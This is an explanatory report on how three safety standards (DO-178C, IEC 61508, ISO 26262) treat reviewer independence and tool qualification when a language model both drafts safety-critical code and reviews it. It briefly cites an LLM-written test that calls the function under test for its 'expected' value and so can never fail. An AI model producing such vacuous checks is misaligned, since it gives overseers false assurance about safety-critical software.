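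The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, although its successor is well under way. ISO lists Part 8, on supporting processes, as a draft international standard that reached the voting stage on 14 October 2026. ISO's *WD 26262-7.2* describes a draft replacement for Part 7 that exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out. If that exemption applies throughout the series, projects that have already started can finish under the present rules.

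### Degrees I0 to I3

For each confirmation measure, Part 2 sets a degree of independence from I0 to I3.

| Degree | Is the measure required? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended | Someone other than the author |
| I1 | Required | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Required | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Required | Someone from another department or organisation, independent of the one responsible in management, resources and release authority |

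Under I0, a company may skip a confirmation measure, but it may not present a check performed by the author as one.

I2 deals with pressure from a shared team leader. Two programmers with the same leader may both want the software to pass review because the leader has promised it by Friday. A reviewer from another team has a different leader, though both leaders may still answer to the same head of department.

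I3 removes that link too. "Release authority" is the power to decide that a work product is ready to use. A reviewer lacks the independence I3 requires if the head of braking development can release a document over the reviewer's objection or move the reviewer to other work. This level of independence is close to what IEC 61508 requires of an independent organisation, but ISO 26262 explicitly allows a department to provide it.

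Table 1 of ISO 26262-2:2018 sets the degree for each measure at each ASIL. ISO sells the standard, and a project should confirm these values in its own copy:

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety analyses | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
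| Functional safety assessment | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The required independence increases most regularly for the safety analyses, which trace how faults in parts of the system could lead to danger. At ASIL A and B, another member of the team can review them. At ASIL C the reviewer must have a different direct superior, and at ASIL D the reviewer must come from a different department. The integration and test strategy never needs more than I2 independence.

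The hazard analysis requires I3 even at ASIL A, probably because it determines the ASIL, which sets how much independence nearly everything else requires. If its author rated a hazard too low and only a teammate reviewed the rating, the mistake would also weaken the later checks that might have exposed it. In the adaptive cruise control example from the first section, Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported the rating for how easily a driver could recover. A reviewer from outside the department would have more freedom to ask for that evidence.

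### Two meanings of independence

Part 1 of ISO 26262 defines independence as the absence, between two or more elements, of dependent failures that could lead to the violation of a safety goal, or as organisational separation between the parties performing an action. An element is a part of the system, such as a sensor, a processor or a piece of software.

The 1997 draft of Part 4 of IEC 61508 gives the mathematical idea behind the first meaning. Two failures, A and B, are dependent only if

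P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a car has two brake-pressure sensors, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. Now suppose the sensors share a power supply that has a one in ten thousand chance of failing that year. This makes a double failure at least a hundred times more likely, even if each sensor is itself as reliable as before.

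ISO 26262 applies this meaning of independence to the design of the vehicle's systems, mainly in Part 9. Clause 5 allows engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower ASIL if the elements are sufficiently independent. Clause 7 covers the analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for common causes such as shared power supplies and shared software. Two sensors designed by different departments can still have such causes in common, so separate design teams don't make them independent in this sense.

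For the confirmation measures in clauses 6.4.9 to 6.4.12 of Part 2, ISO 26262 defines independence as organisational separation, in degrees from I0 to I3. A reviewer from another department who reports to a different director satisfies I3. No degree requires evidence that the reviewer and the author would make different mistakes.

IEC 61508 makes a similar division but does not use one word for both meanings. The 1997 draft applies common-cause failure to separate channels of a system, such as two sensors measuring the same pressure, and not to the people who assess it. Both standards therefore have a well-developed way to look for shared causes of failure, but their rules for choosing an assessor do not require it.

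### The ASIL D braking function with human checkers

Suppose a supplier's braking department has a software team and a test team, each with its own leader, and both leaders report to the head of braking. The company also has a functional safety department, which has its own budget and reports to the director of quality.

When a programmer on the software team writes the braking code and a teammate reviews it against its requirements, the review is verification, as in the SIL 3 case. Part 2 does not require a confirmation review of source code, so the degrees of independence from I0 to I3 do not apply to this check.

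The test team writes the integration and test strategy. The strategy's confirmation review needs I2 at ASIL D, so a software team engineer who did not help write the strategy could carry it out. That engineer would qualify because the two teams have different leaders, even though both leaders report to the head of braking.

The same engineer could not review the safety analyses, which need I3. These have to go to the functional safety department or an outside firm, as do the hazard analysis and the functional safety assessment. The company would also need to check how the department works in practice, because its separate place on the organisation chart may not be enough if the head of braking decides how many safety engineers it can assign to the project.

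The safety engineer doing the I3 assessment may never have designed a brake and will depend partly on the braking department's documents. The assessment would therefore be a poor replacement for the teammate's review.

### The three standards compared

DO-178C requires the least separation between author and checker of the three standards, but it applies its rule most directly to requirements and code. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require greater separation for the people who assess the system or confirm its most important documents. None of the three strictly requires a separate company, even at its highest safety level.

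| | DO-178C (2011) | IEC 61508 (2010) | ISO 26262 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities with set independence requirements | Many verification objectives at Levels A and B, and quality assurance | Functional safety assessment | Confirmation reviews, functional safety audits and functional safety assessments |
| Who must be separate | The person who verifies an item | The assessor, or the assessor's department or organisation | The person who carries out the confirmation measure |
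| From whom | The developer of that item | Those who carry out, or are responsible for, the phase under assessment | The author and, at higher degrees, the author's team or department |
| Greatest separation required | A different person | An organisation with separate management and resources | A department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority |

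## When a tool may replace a human check

DO-178C does not define when a tool's check is equivalent to a person's, but all three standards have detailed rules on when engineers may trust a tool. The committees wrote these rules for compilers, code generators and test software. A company that wanted to rely on model M's review would have to show that M meets them.

### Relying on output that nobody checks

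A tool needs qualification when engineers rely on its output without checking it another way. Under DO-178C, this applies when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. A tool that plays no part in satisfying an objective needs no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Engineer B can therefore use M to look for bugs, provided that B then reviews the code properly and the company claims credit only for B's review.

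For example, a faulty compiler could introduce errors into a correct program, but companies don't usually qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program afterwards.

DO-178C requires a qualified tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces (quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*). *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the qualification rules by the consultant Frédéric Pothon (2013), explains that the committee wanted to encourage the use of tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

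A tool is qualified for one use on one airborne system. The company names the tool in its certification plan. The next project can reuse much of the evidence but has to make its own claim, so a supplier can't sell M as "qualified" in general.

### The code generator as a precedent

A code generator turns a design model, such as a diagram of control logic, into source code. A company can qualify the generator or check the code it produces.

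To qualify a generator that turns diagrams into code, its developer has to write down every translation rule, verify those rules, and test that the generator follows them. Pothon compares the effort to that of developing the flight software. Once the generator is qualified, the company using it can claim credit for most of the source code checks without reviewing the code. Someone still has to analyse the worst-case running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

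If the company leaves the generator unqualified, it has to verify the generated code as if a programmer had written it, with no reduction in testing. EASA's *Proposed CM-SWCEH-002 Issue 1*, a set of replies to comments from the DO-178B period, allows this.

The company can also automate the check. In *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a second generator produces its own version of the code from the same diagram, and a checker compares the two versions. The second generator and the checker together act as a verification tool, so they need only the lowest level of qualification, even for Level A software, where the first generator would otherwise have needed the highest.

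M cannot follow the first route, because nobody can write down the rules by which it turns a requirement into code. A company that uses M as a programmer therefore has to verify the code M writes. The two-generator arrangement looks like a promising model for using a second session of M to verify it, but DO-330's supporting text sets a condition on how the two tools are related.

### Criteria and levels in DO-178C

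Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts tools by the harm an error in them could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the company also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing another verification or development process.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the company claims nothing beyond the check that the tool performs.

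The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding, and the FAA sets out the levels in its advisory circular:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks whether code follows the company's coding standard falls under criterion 3 if the company claims credit only for that check. If the company also uses the result to justify skipping some tests, criterion 2 applies. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them. Pothon gives this as the reason for the higher qualification level.

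In the running example, M's first session writes Level A source code, so it falls under criterion 1 and would require TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. The second session reviews the code against its low-level requirements, so it falls under criterion 3 and requires TQL-5. If the company used M's clean review to justify running fewer tests, the second session would move to criterion 2 and require TQL-4.

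TQL-5 requires surprisingly little evidence for a tool that reviews flight-control code. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, it has 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1, and requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. The company has to state what it needs the tool to do, show that the installed tool does it, and analyse the tool's known problems. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, verification of the tool against that description, and more detail about its architecture. M's supplier could hardly provide these, so the company would be wise to keep its claim within criterion 3.

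But M can write code without TQL-1 qualification only if its outputs are, in the Forum's words, "verified independently of the tool". If both sessions of M count as one tool, the second session's review does not meet that condition, and M as programmer would still need TQL-1 unless someone else checked the code. If they count as two tools, the review may meet it. The Forum's paper does not address when two uses of one model count as one tool.

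### Who tests the tool

A tool's operational requirements set out what its users need from it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explained in FTP 1041 that, at TQL-1 and TQL-2 only, the tool's developers should not write the tests against these requirements.

This rule would not apply to M as a reviewer, because that role needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. Even if it did apply, an avionics company would already satisfy it, since its engineers did not train M. The rule separates a tool from the people who test it, but does not address whether the reviewing tool resembles the tool that wrote the code.

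A company might also want M to write the tests for M's own qualification. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a tool used to develop or verify another tool may need qualification, but only if the other tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4. At TQL-5, DO-330 would not require the company to qualify M as a test writer.

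Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an example of a test that a language model might write for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets the "expected" temperature by calling the function under test, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail, even if the conversion is wrong.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508

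IEC 61508 sorts the software tools that engineers use during development into three classes. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for developers and assessors, reproduces the definitions:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the safety system's executable code. A text editor is an example.
- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one in the executable software.
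- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code, as a compiler does.

T2 and T3 tools need documentation that clearly defines their behaviour and any constraints on their use. The project also has to assess how heavily it relies on each tool and how the tool might fail, and then take suitable precautions, such as avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions engineers use, checking the output, or using diverse tools for the same purpose. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification, based on successful use in similar applications, documented validation, or both.

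Under IEC 61508, M is a T3 tool when it drafts the logic for the reactor's shutdown function and a T2 tool when it checks that logic. A project can choose output checking as one of its precautions, but this does not change the tool's class. Under DO-178C, whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether anyone checks its output.

In the earlier SIL 3 example, however, M does the functional safety assessment, which goes well beyond the testing and verification that T2 covers. A T2 classification might support an assessor's use of M to search the design for gaps, but it would not make M the independent department or organisation that SIL 3 requires.

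### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

Under Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8:2018, a project first rates its use of a tool in two ways. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the project can argue that a malfunction cannot introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* rates how likely the project is to prevent the malfunction or catch its effects. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains that this rating is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 in all other cases.

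The two ratings give a *tool confidence level* (TCL). The numbering can mislead, because TCL1 is the best result:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Validas, a company that specialises in qualifying tools, warns in *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* that engineers must then verify everything the tool produces and should not rely on it being right.

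For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard accepts four methods: increased confidence from past use, evaluation of the supplier's development process, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. At ASIL D, it prefers the last two. The makers of Pulsar2, a neural network compiler, rated it TI2 and TD3, and therefore TCL3. According to the Pulsar2 documentation, they qualified it mainly by validation, with a test suite that covers all its requirements.

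If M reviews the code for the ASIL D braking function, its impact is TI2 because it could miss an error. Its detection rating depends on the project's other checks. If an engineer also reads all the code carefully, TD1 and TCL1 may be justified, but then M hasn't replaced the human reviewer. If only tests follow, the engineers have to estimate how many of M's misses the tests would catch. Tests written by another session of M could contain the same misreading as the code, so TD3 would be prudent. The company would then have to validate M by testing, unless M's supplier had developed it under a safety standard, which is unlikely.

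| | M drafts the code | M reviews the code |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | Criterion 1: TQL-1 unless someone verifies the code | Criterion 3: TQL-5, or criterion 2 and TQL-4 if the company drops other checks |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | T3 | T2 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2: TCL depends on later checks | TI2: TCL3 unless later checks would probably catch a miss |

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both treat a tool that misses errors as less dangerous than one that introduces them. ISO 26262 puts both kinds in TI2 and bases the tool confidence level on the chance of detection. As in the SIL 3 case, these classifications would not qualify M to carry out a confirmation measure, because the independence degrees I0 to I3 apply to people and departments.

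### Why learned tools are hard to qualify

A *learned tool* gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Olivier Charrier of the embedded-software company Wind River listed the resulting problems in *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), his slides for a June 2026 workshop. He points out that a model's answers are probabilistic, and asks how it was trained, whether anyone can estimate its rates of false alarms and missed errors, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. He concludes that a human has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes. At TQL-5, some of these problems are less serious than they look, but others would remain however capable the model became.

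The operational requirements for a coding-standard checker can list the rules it enforces. For M, the corresponding requirement would be to detect every place where code fails to implement its low-level requirements, and every undocumented function. That requirement is easy to write, but no one can test it completely. DO-330 also requires the company to check that the operational requirements are complete enough for the credit it claims, so a vague requirement would be unlikely to pass.

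The best answer is to limit how M is used. The company might let M review only short functions in one programming language, against requirements written to a fixed template, and claim only that M detects certain defects, such as wrong comparison signs and missing time limits. The company can test these claims, but someone else must look for every other kind of defect, so B would still be reading the code.

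Sampling settings can make a language model answer the same question differently each time. Even with those settings fixed, a shared online service can give varying answers, because changes in its workload can alter the order of the arithmetic. A company can largely avoid this variation by running a frozen copy of M on its own computers with every setting fixed.

Repeatable output can still be wrong, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out about established engineering tools. A frozen M that takes "last valid value" to mean "last value received" will make the same mistake every time. Running M repeatedly with different random settings could catch some chance misses, but not a misreading that it makes on every run. Even with fixed settings, M can still change its verdict when a programmer renames a variable.

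Not knowing how the supplier trained the tool matters less at TQL-5, because the company does not need evidence about the tool's development. Pothon confirms that a user can qualify a commercial tool at this level without any data from its vendor. The user still has to analyse the tool's known problems, which is difficult if the vendor doesn't publish them. At TQL-4 and above, the missing development evidence is a direct obstacle to qualification.

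Secret training data also makes test results harder to trust. If M was trained on the test cases or their published solutions, it could do well on them from memory and still fail on new code. The company can write new cases and keep them private, but good cases are expensive, and a supplier that runs M online may receive them whenever the company runs the tests.

**Supplier updates.** A supplier may replace a model several times during one aircraft project. The FAA requires an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. Under IEC 61508, the 61508 Association expects a project to qualify every new version of a tool. The project can rely on earlier evidence if the new version is unlikely to contain new faults, but the Association warns against assuming this for complex tools such as compilers. The same warning should apply to a retrained model.

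Conventional tools have this problem too. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that checks software by mathematical methods, each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. The company can freeze M, its instructions and the surrounding software most easily if the supplier publishes the model's weights. It then has to do without later improvements and keep M running for as long as it needs the tool. If the model were available only online, the company would need a contract that stopped the supplier from changing or withdrawing that version.

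**Error rates that depend on the input.** Statistical testing can put a limit on how often M misses defects. Suppose M reviews *n* defective pieces of code and catches the defect in every one. If its true miss rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of roughly

*p* ≤ 3/*n*

If the tool missed none of 300 defects, the company could claim a miss rate of at most about 1%. Claiming a rate of one in ten thousand would require about 30,000 defects with no misses. Tan stresses that such guarantees depend on a fixed configuration and stated assumptions about sampling. Updating the tool or using test cases that differ from the real work would invalidate the result.

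The second condition is particularly hard to satisfy when M reviews its own code. The company would need to test M on defects that M produced naturally, because catching 300 typical human mistakes planted in good code would not show that M can catch its own. If one in a hundred of M's functions contains a defect, collecting 300 defects would take about 30,000 functions, and people would have to find them by a method that does not depend on M.

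To judge whether M's miss rate was good enough, the company would also have to test its own reviewers on the same code, since NASA's survey did not measure how many errors human reviewers miss.

Service experience might provide some evidence more cheaply. Pothon suggests first qualifying a tool at TQL-5 and recording the results while the other checks continue. If one of those checks never finds an error, the record could support moving the tool to TQL-4 and dropping that check. A company could use M the same way while B still reviews everything, but the record would apply only to the frozen version of M.

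### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on learned tools has mostly found ways to avoid qualifying them. In a September 2025 talk, Seres said qualification under DO-330 was "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres proposed that companies track every item an AI system generates, record whether a person has reviewed it, and use separate models trained and verified for particular tasks. Seres works at Astra Labs, which is developing a product based on similar ideas.

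The talk relied on measurements from early 2025, when models could reliably finish only tasks that take a person a few minutes. Models can do far more now, which should reduce their error rates. But a more capable model does not give its user a complete specification, the supplier's development records or a stable version.

Tan goes further and lets AI-generated work into an engineering process without relying on the AI system's own judgement. Tan's method is to divide a project into small units of work and specify for each whether AI should take part and what must happen before anyone accepts its output. In a trial, the design of an aircraft wing spar was divided into 17 units, and a model wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry. Conventional software ran 23 fixed checks on the result, which passed them all at the first attempt.

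Tan's trial relies on the conventional checker, much as engineers rely on a qualified tool to check an unqualified code generator. This works well if engineers can turn the requirement into something a program can calculate. Tan separates whether the checker is sound from whether the calculation captures what the engineers wanted. For "last valid value", someone must first decide what "valid" means, and a checker given the wrong meaning will approve the wrong code. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the process would earn certification.

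*Generation and Verification* (2026) reports a trial of a coding assistant on active projects at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The assistant can write and verify code, and developers used the verification function most, often on code they had written themselves. They did not fully trust its output, despite its good scores. The trial shows that engineers find such a tool useful for reviewing code, but it did not test whether the tool could replace a company's own code review.

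*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) similarly concludes that language models used as engineering tools can bring substantial benefits, but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards. None of these projects qualified a learned tool to replace a human check.

### Whether the checking tool must differ from the tool that did the work

DO-330 comes closest to requiring this. Its FAQ D.7 covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, which is how a company would have to present M in the running example. It calls for avoiding common causes, so that one error does not affect both tools. Pothon quotes two ways to do this. Separate people can develop the checking tool in a separate process, though not necessarily in a different organisation. The checking tool can also use a different technical approach, like checking the answer to an algebra problem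 by a second method.

Two sessions of M meet neither description, because the same people developed both in a single process and both use the same parameters to reach their answers. Pothon argues that tools cannot count as dissimilar if they share code components such as libraries, and that even sharing a programming language might be a problem because the tools would use the same compiler. Two sessions of one model share much more than that, so they would not count as dissimilar under Pothon's criterion.

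Pothon's 2013 guide adds that a stricter condition, "independence between tools", applies where the verification objective itself requires independence. One such objective, at Level A, is that source code comply with low-level requirements. But DO-330's frequently asked questions are explanations, not new guidance, and Pothon's views on dissimilar tools are personal. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed dissimilar tools but could not agree, and it withdrew the proposed paper.

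European regulators had already discussed the problem under DO-178B. A proposed EASA rule offered lighter treatment for tools that both develop and verify software if the applicant could show partitioning between the two functions. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority doubted that applicants, who rarely see a tool's detailed design, could rule out a common element that caused the same error in both functions. EASA replied that applicants who could not show partitioning would not get the lighter treatment. M's user would struggle to show partitioning because both of M's functions use the same network.

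IEC 61508 has no equivalent condition in its tool classes. Diverse tools are one of several precautions, and a project can choose another. In ISO 26262, the question arises only through the detection rating. An engineer who rates M's drafting as TD1 because M will review the code has to justify high confidence that the review session will catch the drafting session's errors, but clause 11 does not require a different tool for the review.

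## The case that an assessor built on the same model satisfies the wording

DO-330's explanatory text on common causes comes closest to a rule against M checking its own work, but it adds no requirements. A company could therefore argue that a review by a second session of M complies with the standards as written.

The rules require separation between people and, at the higher grades, between departments or organisations. M is not a person, a department or an organisation. Engineer A accepted the code and is responsible for it, while Engineer B is responsible for the review. DO-178C also expressly allows a company to use a tool to achieve equivalence to human verification, so the company doesn't need to treat M as an engineer.

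The committees also knew how to write rules about shared causes of failure. ISO 26262 has such rules for the parts of a car, and the FAA's list of DO-178C's contents includes section 12.3.2.1, "Independence of Multiple-Version Dissimilar Software", which concerns separate programs that do the same job, so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all. The definition of verification independence contains no such condition. The company could argue that the committee left it out on purpose, though more likely nobody in 2011 was thinking about a reviewer that could also have written the code. The company doesn't have to show why the condition is missing if the question is only what the wording requires.

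### Shared training among human reviewers

Suppose A and B took the same degree and joined the company in the same month, and the same senior engineer wrongly told them both that "last valid value" means the last value received. If A writes code based on that mistake, B will approve it. DO-178C still counts B as independent, however similar their backgrounds, because B did not develop the code.

If shared training disqualified a reviewer, many ordinary human reviews would fail as well. Two engineers do have much less in common than two sessions of the same model. The reviewing engineer may once have worked on an aircraft where a bad sensor reading caused trouble, whereas the model's second session has no experience that the first lacked. But no clause in the three standards limits how similar two checkers can be.

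The comparison only partly supports the case for M, however. DO-178C accepts B's review simply because B is not the developer, without evidence of how many errors B misses. A tool must first be qualified, and its work must be equivalent to a person's. Showing that human reviewers also share blind spots does not help establish that equivalence.

### Who makes this argument

No one prominent seems to have defended a same-model assessor in print. LDRA's August 2025 article *AVIATION SOFTWARE* comes closest. It repeats LDRA's view that a qualified tool can make a separate person unnecessary, and adds that automation reduces human bias and gives more repeatable results. But the article covers qualified verification tools in general and doesn't discuss AI. The case for a same-model assessor is therefore an interpretation that the standards' wording allows, based partly on LDRA's more general claim.

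The *DO-178C* page of V-Model Extension, an open-source project, paraphrases the independence rule as requiring "someone (or something) other than the developer". The page has no official standing, but it also supports the idea that a tool can be the independent checker. In this project, an AI system writes development documents and fixed scripts audit their coverage. The project claims independence because the scripts, not the AI, generate the audits. That reasoning, however, would rule out M, which wrote the code it is checking.

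### Three ways to use M in a Level A review

The company could use M in three ways. B could read the code with M's help, B could sign M's review without repeating it, or the company could add M's report to the verification records with no human review.

If B reads the code, the review satisfies the wording. DO-178C, as quoted by the programming-tool supplier AdaCore, describes a review as an inspection that may be "guided by a checklist or similar aid". A list of suspicious lines from M is such an aid, even though M also wrote those lines.

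However, an aid can take over more of the review than it seems to. In a variant of Pothon's two-generator arrangement, an engineer compares the two versions of the code by hand. The second generator still needs TQL-5, because the engineer relies on its version instead of going back to the design. Similarly, B might ask M what the airspeed requirement means and then check the code against M's explanation. Even after reading every line, B would have relied on M for the one point that A and M got wrong.

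If B only signs M's review, the company's best argument is that DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities, and A is responsible for the code while B is responsible for the verdict on it. But for verification, the definition also requires someone other than the developer to perform the activity, and B has not performed it. The signature also doesn't remove the need to qualify M. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an independent check exempts a tool from qualification only if it includes confirming the activity that the tool automates. B has confirmed only that M produced a report. The company therefore has to rely on the allowance for tools.

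Removing B changes little, because B's signature did not count as a review, but the records would then accurately show who or what read the code. The company still has to qualify M and show equivalence. It would also be wise to make someone other than A responsible for the check, because the definition separates responsibilities and M cannot hold any.

### Who developed the code

It is easy to say who the developer is when one person typed the code. Here M drafted it and A accepted it.

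The company will want to name A as the developer. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* partly supports this, because it holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they created the evidence, and does not treat AI systems as accountable. On this view, M is part of A's equipment, like a text editor. Neither B nor M's second session is A, so the review passes this part of the test.

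The developer could instead be M. In a comment on an earlier EASA proposal, the British defence technology company QinetiQ argued that a code generator needs no qualification if engineers verify its output the way they would verify a human programmer's. The comment was not EASA's view and concerned conventional generators, but QinetiQ was treating the generator's output much like a programmer's. If M is the developer, it is checking its own work in the second session. A wrote nothing, so A could act as the independent reviewer, and the company would need only one engineer.

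A company can't call M the developer so that A can review an item, and also call A the developer so that M can review the same item. The safest course is to exclude both from the review, since A wrote the instructions for M and may have edited the result.

On the wording alone, A is the better candidate for the developer, because the rule contrasts the developer with "someone" else, which suggests that the developer is also a person. This reading favours the company, but it also means that A must stay out of the second session. If A writes the review instructions and explains that the code should keep the last value received, M will check the code against A's misreading. B should write the instructions and give M the original requirement.

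### What M's review must be equivalent to

DO-178C has no test for equivalence, so the result depends on what the company compares M's review with.

Equivalence might mean matching an ordinary competent review. The company would then have to show that M can do the job, and DO-178C already has a process for deciding when to trust a tool. Once M has qualified at TQL-5, the company could claim to have shown equivalence. This is close to LDRA's reading of the allowance.

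The human activity that M has to match could instead be an independent review, meaning a check by someone who did not develop the code, because the allowance for tools is part of the definition of independence. Since M in practice wrote the code, it would then have to be good at catching the errors that it tends to make itself.

The two comparisons give the same result for a conventional checking tool, because the tool had no part in writing the code. They differ only when the same tool writes and checks the code, which may explain why nobody had to choose between them before.

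If qualification alone were enough, A could write and run the tests that qualify M, and M could then provide the "independent" approval of A's code. The additional independence requirements in tool qualification don't clearly prevent this. Holloway and Graydon's analysis of DO-178C and DO-330 for the FAA shows that these requirements begin only at TQL-2, where they cover 16 objectives, with 11 more at TQL-1. As a reviewer, M needs only TQL-5. A certification authority could reasonably conclude from this odd result that the committee meant equivalence to include more than qualification.

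DO-248C explains a similar phrase, "equivalent software verification process activity", in a question that the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists among its references. That question concerns the sections on dissimilar software and multiple simulators, not the definition of independence.

The company could not avoid the problem by running M several times or adding another unqualified model. Pothon puts the credit for any number of unqualified tools at *n* × 0 = 0. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017), published after the Forum had withdrawn its earlier attempt, concludes that using dissimilar tools is not a substitute for qualification, although it can change whether a tool needs qualification and at what level. Pothon knows of projects that were allowed to use two unqualified tools in place of a qualified one, but for simple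 jobs such as comparing two files. Whether two files differ has one right answer that anyone can check, but whether code captures the meaning of a requirement does not.

In Europe, a company that cannot settle the meaning of "equivalence" can propose a different means of compliance, which EASA has to approve for the particular product or article. The company would then have to defend the safety of its whole approach instead of showing that M fits the definition of independence. Approval for one aircraft would not automatically apply to the next.

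### Whether M can be the "person" in the SIL 3 and ASIL D cases

So far the company's argument has depended on M not being a person. The FAA roadmap also supports this part of the argument, because it includes the principle that engineers should treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. The roadmap mostly concerns AI on board aircraft, and it gives this principle partly because human-like language makes it unclear who is responsible for safety.

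DO-178C lets a tool do a person's checking, so the company's case under that standard does not depend on M being a person. The independence rules in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 contain no such allowance, so if M is not a person, it cannot be the independent person they require.

Even if M counted as a person, it would still not be an independent person under IEC 61508, because the standard requires separation from the activities of the phase under assessment and M drafted the shutdown logic. M does meet the definition's requirement of having no direct responsibility for that phase, but only because it has no responsibility for anything.

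In the SIL 3 case, suppose an assessor from the process safety department uses M to search the specification for gaps, then questions the engineers and reaches a judgement. This satisfies the wording if an independent department is enough for this reactor.

If the assessor signs M's report without examining the project, the assessor's department is as separate as before and still meets the table of minimum independence, but nobody has assessed the project. Running M does not count as the department's assessment, even if the company compares M to a calculation program. An engineer who uses a calculation program still decides what the result means for the plant, and here nobody has done so. If the company files M's report with no assessor at all, it has no independent department or organisation to name.

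The same reasoning applies to the ASIL D case. A reviewer in the functional safety department can use M to find weak points in the braking function's safety analyses, provided that the reviewer also checks the analyses personally and meets the conditions for I3. A reviewer who only signs M's findings has not done the confirmation review, even though their position in the organisation is suitably independent.

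ISO 26262 gives the company a slightly better argument when no human reviews the analyses. Part 1 defines organisational independence as separation between the "parties" performing an action, so the company could claim that the functional safety department is the party performing the review when it runs M. Part 2 makes this claim hard to accept, because even I0, the lowest degree, requires a person other than the author, and I3 only adds conditions about where that person works.

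The company's position is much stronger on routine checks of the shutdown logic and the braking code, because these independence rules don't cover those checks. A second session of M can do these checks if the project meets the requirements for tools, although the coming edition of IEC 61508 may change this for the shutdown logic.

The table gives the result for each use of M. "Silent" means that the wording does not settle the question.

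| | A human does the check, with M as an aid | A human signs M's review | No human reviews the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C: Level A code review | Met: B is not the developer | Silent: B did not do the check, and the standard does not define equivalence for M | Silent for the same reason, but someone other than A should be responsible for the check |
| IEC 61508: routine check of SIL 3 logic | Silent: no minimum independence | Silent: no minimum independence | Silent: no minimum independence |
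| IEC 61508: SIL 3 functional safety assessment | Met if the assessor's department or organisation is separate enough | Not met: the assessor is separate but has made no assessment | Not met: no person, department or organisation has made an assessment |
| ISO 26262: ASIL D code review | Silent: no degree of independence applies | Silent: no degree of independence applies | Silent: no degree of independence applies |
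| ISO 26262: ASIL D review of safety analyses | Met if the reviewer satisfies I3 | Not met: the reviewer has not done the review | Not met: even I0 requires someone other than the author |

None of the standards clearly allows M to be the only reviewer where it requires independence. The company's best case is Level A code review, and even there it would need the authority to agree about equivalence. Holloway and Graydon's report for the FAA found DO-178C unclear on another point, how a project must show that its records are complete and correct. They suggested that some of the reported variation in the effort needed for approval may arise because assessors demand different amounts of proof. Two companies that make the same argument for M might well get different answers.

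### Two companies that rent one model

Suppose the chemical company uses M to design the shutdown function and hires an outside firm to assess it. The firm's assessor does the work properly, but uses M to search the documents and draft the findings. Both companies rent M from the same supplier.

The two companies have different managers, so the dispute is over whether M is one of the "other resources" that independent organisations should keep separate under the 1997 draft of IEC 61508.

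The company can argue that the phrase concerns staff, money and control. Renting M gives neither company power over the other's people or budget, any more than renting offices from the same landlord would. An outside firm such as Intertek could rent M and still have its own management and assessors.

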